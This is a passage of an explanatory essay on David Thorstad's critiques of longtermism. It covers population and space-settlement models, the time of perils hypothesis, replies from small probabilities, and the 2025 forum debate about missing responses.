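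Thorstad cites Alexandrie and Eden's work as a reason to worry more about wars and famines, whose effects on the number of future lives could come within a factor of ten or a hundred of extinction's. This challenges the priority of preventing extinction but doesn't lower its value, since Alexandrie and Eden assume that the future contains vast numbers of lives. They construct a package of bed nets and investment that would add 2.75 × 10^11 future lives per $100, about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for biosecurity. They warn against taking this result literally, because it requires one model of fertility to hold indefinitely. Similarly, the losses from a war would last for a million years only if nothing ever pulled the population back towards a limit.

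### Slower settlement of space

Thorstad next grants that humanity will spread through space and fill whatever it reaches. He uses a 2023 model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health) for certain. The other raises humanity's probability of surviving the next thousand years by a tiny amount, d. If humanity survives, it then settles the stars in an expanding sphere around Earth until it goes extinct.

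Let s be the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed, a the annual risk of extinction, and ρ the number of stars per cubic light-year. Earth yields v_e = 6 billion QALYs a year and each settled star yields v_s = 300 million. After t years of expansion the sphere contains (4π/3)ρ(st)^3 stars, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−at). Adding up the expected value over all later years gives

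d × [v_e/a + 8πρv_s s^3/a^4]

as long as the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, where Tarsney treats the density of stars as constant. Speed enters as a cube because it sets the radius of a sphere. Risk enters to the fourth power because a civilisation that lasts twice as long settles a sphere eight times as large and also has twice as long to live in it.

Tarsney sets s at 0.1. The longtermist option then wins if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% per century. Thorstad objects that settlers would have little reason to move on while their new planet still had plenty of room. He assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to become crowded and that the next star is five light-years away, which lowers s to 0.005. That is one-twentieth of Tarsney's speed, so the value of settlement falls by a factor of 20^3 = 8,000. To compensate, the annual risk must be lower by a factor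 of about 8,000^(1/4), or 9.5. Thorstad's threshold is 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.145% per century.

The change could determine which option is better for someone who expects a risk of 1% or 0.5% per century. It doesn't affect the result at 20%, where the longtermist option was already worse, or at 0.01%, where it is still better.

In Thorstad's calculation, a shorter step between stars means slower expansion, so five light-years is not the generous assumption he presents it as. The figure also conflicts with the density of stars in Tarsney's model, about one per 40,000 cubic light-years, which would put neighbouring stars roughly thirty light-years apart. Stars near the Sun are much closer together, but Tarsney averages over a huge sphere that is mostly empty. Thorstad is right that the pace of settlement matters, but if each step covers thirty light-years and takes three centuries of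 travel, the threshold would fall to about 0.45% per century, a third of its original level instead of a ninth.

### Digital minds

All of these estimates count biological humans. Greaves and MacAskill also estimated how many digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, each region could support. Thorstad leaves these out because their possibility, likelihood and value are open questions and because their populations might change very differently from human ones.

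The omission matters because present fertility is a poor predictor of how people will use the resources of space. A couple's decision to have one child is no evidence about what a government or company would do with a galaxy's energy. Creating digital minds also requires no pregnancy and perhaps no parents, so a few people who wanted a huge population could produce one.

Thorstad makes part of this argument himself. Near the end of the paper, he writes that digital populations "programmed to value expansion" may be far more likely than humans to approach their maximum size. He adds that people who value creating such minds might therefore want to focus on their development and safety, even if humans are worse off as a result. He leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. His demographic correction does little to lower the largest estimates unless digital minds are impossible, have no moral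 value or will remain few.

Geruso and Spears can reply that depopulation might reduce the number of scientists and engineers before anyone develops artificial wombs or digital minds. Their own projection leaves a long time to develop them, however, since annual births do not fall to 20 million until about 2345.

### Raising the future population

If only 20 to 30 billion people are still to come, and Earth could support many more, then raising the population may do more good than preventing extinction. Thorstad suggests that it could be orders of magnitude more important.

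Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% per century. Lowering the probability of extinction now by one percentage point saves about 300 million of the expected 30 billion lives. Raising the chance that the population stabilises at ten billion by one percentage point adds nearly ten billion lives, because that future contains about a trillion. The second option is worth over thirty times as many lives. But at a risk of 20% per century, the stable population would have only about 40 billion future members, and most of the advantage disappears.

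Nobody yet knows how to achieve that percentage-point change. Geruso and Spears find that policies to raise fertility have rarely, if ever, produced large, lasting changes, and that coercive ones typically wreck people's lives. They recommend research into why fertility is falling.

Thorstad's implication also depends on his totalism. He notes that if neutrality is right, many efforts to increase the population would achieve little. But neutrality also removes most of the reason to count future lives when estimating how bad extinction would be. A longtermist who relies on those lives to justify preventing extinction therefore can't dismiss population growth by arguing that people who never exist lose nothing.

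## The time of perils hypothesis and the reply from small probabilities

Thorstad's first two corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction so much because they keep the risk constant. If the danger passes within a few centuries and never returns, much of that value comes back. Thorstad discusses this possibility mainly in *High risk, low reward*, a *Philosophy & Public Affairs* paper that grew out of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022).

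### Why higher risk does not strengthen the case

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors can expect 1/r centuries, counting the one they have just lived through, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Removing all risk for a century is worth as much as one century. Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world, because the survivors can expect less time ahead of them.

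Thorstad credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and Ord had made a similar point with it in *The Precipice*. Thorstad extends it to futures in which each century is worth more than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when r is 20% and about 50,000 when r is 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the longtermist's case, but it helps optimists about risk far more than pessimists. Lasting reductions don't help the pessimist much either, since cutting the risk by 90% in every future century is worth only 45 centuries when r is 20%.

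Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip". Longtermists often argue that extinction is likely, and their critics argue that it is unlikely, so each side may have been strengthening the other's case. He adds that risk may be harder to reduce where it is already low. A risk of 0.2%, for instance, cannot be cut by a full percentage point.

The *Ethics* paper applies this result to published estimates. Bostrom's sentence about 10^8 lives and the biosecurity model both rely on the unstated assumption of a long run of safe centuries. The paper also treats population as a separate reason the estimates are inflated, since humanity could survive for a million years in small numbers.

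### If the danger passes

Suppose that risk is 20% per century and someone cuts this century's risk by one percentage point. If risk then stays at 20%, the gain is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries of value. Now suppose that it falls to one in a million after two centuries and stays there. Those who survive this century have an 80% chance of surviving the next, and can then expect about a million more. The gain is

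0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 8,000 centuries

or 160,000 times as much. But the danger has to pass quickly. If it lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut adds only about 0.2 centuries, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

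*High risk, low reward* gives these values, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16, as in the table.)

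Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far. Pessimists blame the present danger on powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts too vague to justify expecting such a large drop. Even uniting the world's nations would give the largest of them at most twenty times as many people to care about.

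He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can deflect one towards it. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in ten thousand, out of a total existential risk of one in six.

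In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. This is a large omission, because many defenders of the hypothesis rely on that possibility. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *time of perils* reproduces a 2022 comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Some of his reasons, such as cheap ways to detect and contain pathogens, don't depend on AI. But he also expects AI that serves human purposes to block hostile AI, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space don't apply to those two predictions.

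### The reply from small probabilities

A longtermist can accept that the time of perils hypothesis is unproven, or even unlikely, and still use it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell explains why in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025), posted on the forum in October 2025.

The argument begins with uncertainty about which model of the future is right (model uncertainty). Someone who maximises expected value should average over the models, weighting each by their credence in it (how probable they think it is). Using only the most likely model ignores what happens if it is wrong. Chappell cites a 2010 paper in which Ord and colleagues warned that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger.

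The next premise is that a long, safe future deserves more than a negligible credence, perhaps for Shulman's reasons. If so, its enormous value dominates the average. With a 1% credence in the safe future from the example above, the expected gain is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 8,000 ≈ 80 centuries

which is 1,600 times the value under constant risk. Constant risk can be 99% likely and contribute almost nothing to the answer.

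The size of the credence still matters. At a credence of about six in a million, the safe future only doubles the original value of 0.05, and at one in a million it adds less than a fifth. A credence that small yields an astronomical value only if the future is far longer or more populous than the one in the example.

Bentham's Bulldog argues this way in the December 2025 reply to Thorstad. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, which together lower the expected value by a factor of 100. He also gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people only a 0.01% chance of being right. That leaves 10^46 expected people, which he considers enough to outweigh any short-termist intervention. He adds that near-zero risk may not be necessary, since a technologically advanced civilisation could create huge numbers of happy digital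 minds in 10,000 years and then die out.

His further suggestion that the expected value is infinite is less useful. If any chance of infinite value makes an option infinitely good, then bed nets are infinitely good too, since a child saved from malaria might help bring about that value. The infinite expected value is then no reason to prefer either option.

Some defenders also question whether risk should be measured by the century. Suppose a crew must raise a sail once, with a 50% chance of disaster, and is otherwise safe. Nobody knows when they will try. On one simple assumption about the timing, the risk in the coming century is one in six, the same as Ord's estimate for the real world, yet the crew has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely. This kind of danger is called a transition risk. Developing advanced AI might be one, if people only have to get through it once. Nuclear weapons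 look more like a recurring risk, because surviving one century with them doesn't remove them from the next. The constant-risk model suits recurring risks, but it can badly underestimate humanity's prospects if most of the present danger comes from transitions.

### Whether a small credence needs evidence

Replying to comments on his August 2022 forum post, Thorstad had already agreed that on many assumptions a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives astronomical value to reducing existential risk. He objects to the credence itself. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with, that its defenders have offered too little evidence to change that, and that assigning it a probability of 1% does not supply the evidence.

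Thorstad points out that the hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that all of this together deserves a credence near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

The requirement that risk stay low permanently matters because, as Thorstad noted in the 2022 discussion, risk might fall and then occasionally rise again. If one century in every hundred has a risk of 20% in the example above, the expected length of the safe future drops from a million centuries to about 500, and the one-point cut is worth 4 centuries instead of 8,000. That is still eighty times the value under constant risk, but at a credence of 1% it adds only 0.04 centuries.

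A longtermist can reply that risk can fall gradually. A reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* first objected that believing in a vast future requires absurdly low estimates of risk in particular later centuries. The reader then withdrew the objection, having decided that the risk in the Nth century need only shrink in proportion to 1/N and that assuming this is not overconfident.

The expected future is infinite on that pattern, but the expected total grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risks in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about 16 of Bostrom's ten million centuries. Halving each of those risks raises the figure to about 7,000. A gradual decline in risk can therefore support a long future, but the expected length depends heavily on details of the decline that nobody knows.

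Thorstad also argues that anyone can invent unlikely stories with enormous stakes. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because some other god might punish the believers whom Pascal expects God to reward. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10^-100. He says the way to choose between such stories is to argue about their relative plausibility.

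Chappell had allowed for this by excluding cases in which an opposite possibility cancels the good one. In comments on Thorstad's post, he replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He is right about the carols, but some bad futures are more credible. The AI police that could enforce a weapons ban for billions of years could also protect a tyranny for that long. If a quarter of all safe futures were as bad as the others were good, the expected value would fall by half, and it would fall to zero only if bad futures were as likely as good ones.

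Chappell also complained that Thorstad had misread him, since the 1% was an illustration and his main point was about how expected value works. In his 2022 abstract, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and drew a conclusion about the importance of reducing risk. In the later paper, he called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive". Chappell is correct that neither description implies a negligible probability, and this exposes a gap in the earlier argument. A hypothesis with a probability of 10% is probably false, yet in the worked example it would still raise the value of the cut from 0.05 centuries to about 800.

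Closing the gap would require an argument that the probability is below about one in a hundred thousand, and a general suspicion of bold claims may not justify a number that low. If risk was low for most of human history and has recently jumped, the claim that it will stay high forever is also bold. Thorstad has declined to state his own probability because he doesn't think he has given adequate grounds for one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to believe before anyone has produced good evidence, and neither has shown that the other must accept its starting point.

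### Whether the losses add up

Thorstad calls his broader strategy "shedding zeros". Suppose that the best longtermist intervention appears 10^15 times better than the best short-termist one. A credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils hypothesis reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about population, whether the future will be good, and the right moral theory may reduce it further. In an interview excerpted in the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Thorstad said that longtermists answer each of his arguments by saying that their case survives the reduction, and he asked whether it survives all the reductions together.

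Multiplying the losses is correct only if they are independent. Suppose that lasting safety and a vast population each have a probability of 1%. If the two are unrelated, the probability of both is one in ten thousand, which reduces the expected value by a factor of 10,000. But if the same advanced AI would make humanity safe and create digital minds, the probability of both might be close to 1%, which reduces it by a factor of only about 100. A longtermist should therefore ask how likely a vast population is *given* lasting safety.

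Multiplying corrections together can be very misleading when they overlap, as two of Thorstad's own corrections show. A constant risk of 20% and permanently low fertility each reduce MacAskill's estimate by a factor of about a million, but they mostly exclude the same future people. Multiplying the two reductions would leave only about 24,000 people, which is far too low because more people than that are born every two hours.

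Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities altogether, and Monton suggests a threshold of 5 × 10^-16. Greaves and MacAskill have answered that longtermist projects have chances of success well above such thresholds. They estimate that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. But the chance of both preventing a catastrophe and securing a vast future is smaller and, because it depends on several more doubtful assumptions, could fall below the threshold.

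Tarsney had already reached a mixed conclusion on this point, which the philosopher Leonard Dung quoted in Mathers's thread. Tarsney allowed for uncertainty about several parameters at once and found the case for longtermism robust for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Averaging over models may therefore answer Thorstad's arithmetic but still leave longtermists with a gamble that many people would refuse.

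### How much a near-term cut helps

Vasco Grilo, another participant in the thread, raised a problem that remains even if a vast future is fairly likely. Longtermists multiply the probability of reaching lasting safety by the value of the future after that. Grilo knew of no model showing how reducing near-term risk changes that probability. For example, preventing extinction in 2025 might only postpone it to 2026.

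In the worked example, worlds saved by the one-point cut have the usual 80% chance of surviving the next century. But a world that only just avoids catastrophe may be unusually reckless or unstable. If only one in a thousand of the saved worlds survived the next century, the gain would be 10 centuries instead of 8,000, or 0.1 centuries at a credence of 1%.

How serious this is depends on the threat. Deflecting an asteroid removes that threat, and another asteroid of that size is unlikely to arrive soon, but stopping one group from releasing an engineered pathogen does not remove the knowledge of how to make it. Assessing Grilo's objection therefore requires a separate model of each threat, and a high credence in eventual safety cannot replace these models.

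### Cluelessness and the factors nobody has counted

Thorstad also argues that if researchers overlooked three factors that change estimates of the value of preventing extinction by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. This bears on a common objection to longtermism, that we are clueless about the distant effects of our actions. For example, a driver might accidentally kill the future founder of a world government, or that founder's main opponent, and the government might have been good or bad. Many longtermists hoped that preventing extinction would avoid this problem, since we would only need to be confident that the future will be worth having. Thorstad leaves readers to judge how much uncertainty the possibility of further oversights should add.

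Mathers pointed out that missing factors could also raise the estimates, and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for those. Ord's comments suggest two such factors: uncertainty about future risk, and institutions that reduce risk for many centuries.

Symmetrical uncertainty about an estimate can raise the expected value. If the true figure is equally likely to be a thousand times higher or a thousand times lower than the estimate, the average is about 500 times the estimate. An expected value maximiser who takes Thorstad's warning seriously may therefore become more of a longtermist. His point is stronger as an objection to the averaging itself, because people who don't know which factors they have left out have little basis for saying that the errors are symmetrical or for choosing the weights.

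### The 2025 debate about missing responses

Mathers had started the thread on 21 May 2025 to ask whether any leading longtermist or effective altruist organisation had responded properly to Thorstad. He admired the Global Priorities Institute for employing such a persistent critic of the theory it was best known for, but saw little point in inviting criticism that people then ignored.

The economist Philip Trammell gave the most popular answer. He wrote that, as far as he could see, others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject before Thorstad made it, so readers who knew the literature saw nothing new, while newcomers assumed that nobody had replied. But the rebuttal he worked out in detail doesn't address the three corrections. It concerns a different paper, "The Scope of Longtermism", in which Thorstad argues that longtermism holds in relatively few decisions.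 Trammell answered that a donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, so longtermism applies to every decision about where to donate. He also mentioned sending Thorstad an objection to the earlier paper on the time of perils, which Thorstad had been too busy to consider. He didn't explain the objection in the thread.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, came closer to addressing the *Ethics* paper. He referred readers to Shulman's comment on falling risk and argued that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely, since some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear opposing group wants to prevent it. Another participant answered no to Mathers's question, at least for major publications since Thorstad's, and blamed longtermism's loss of momentum after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist work. Trammell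 thought FTX had played only a small part. He wrote that by the time a reply seemed worthwhile, most of the few researchers who could have written one had moved to questions about AI, which was advancing faster than they had expected.

The posts by Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog both appeared later that year, on the forum rather than in a journal. When Thorstad answered them in December 2025, he described *Beyond Longtermism*, which develops the shedding-zeros strategy, as a book manuscript.
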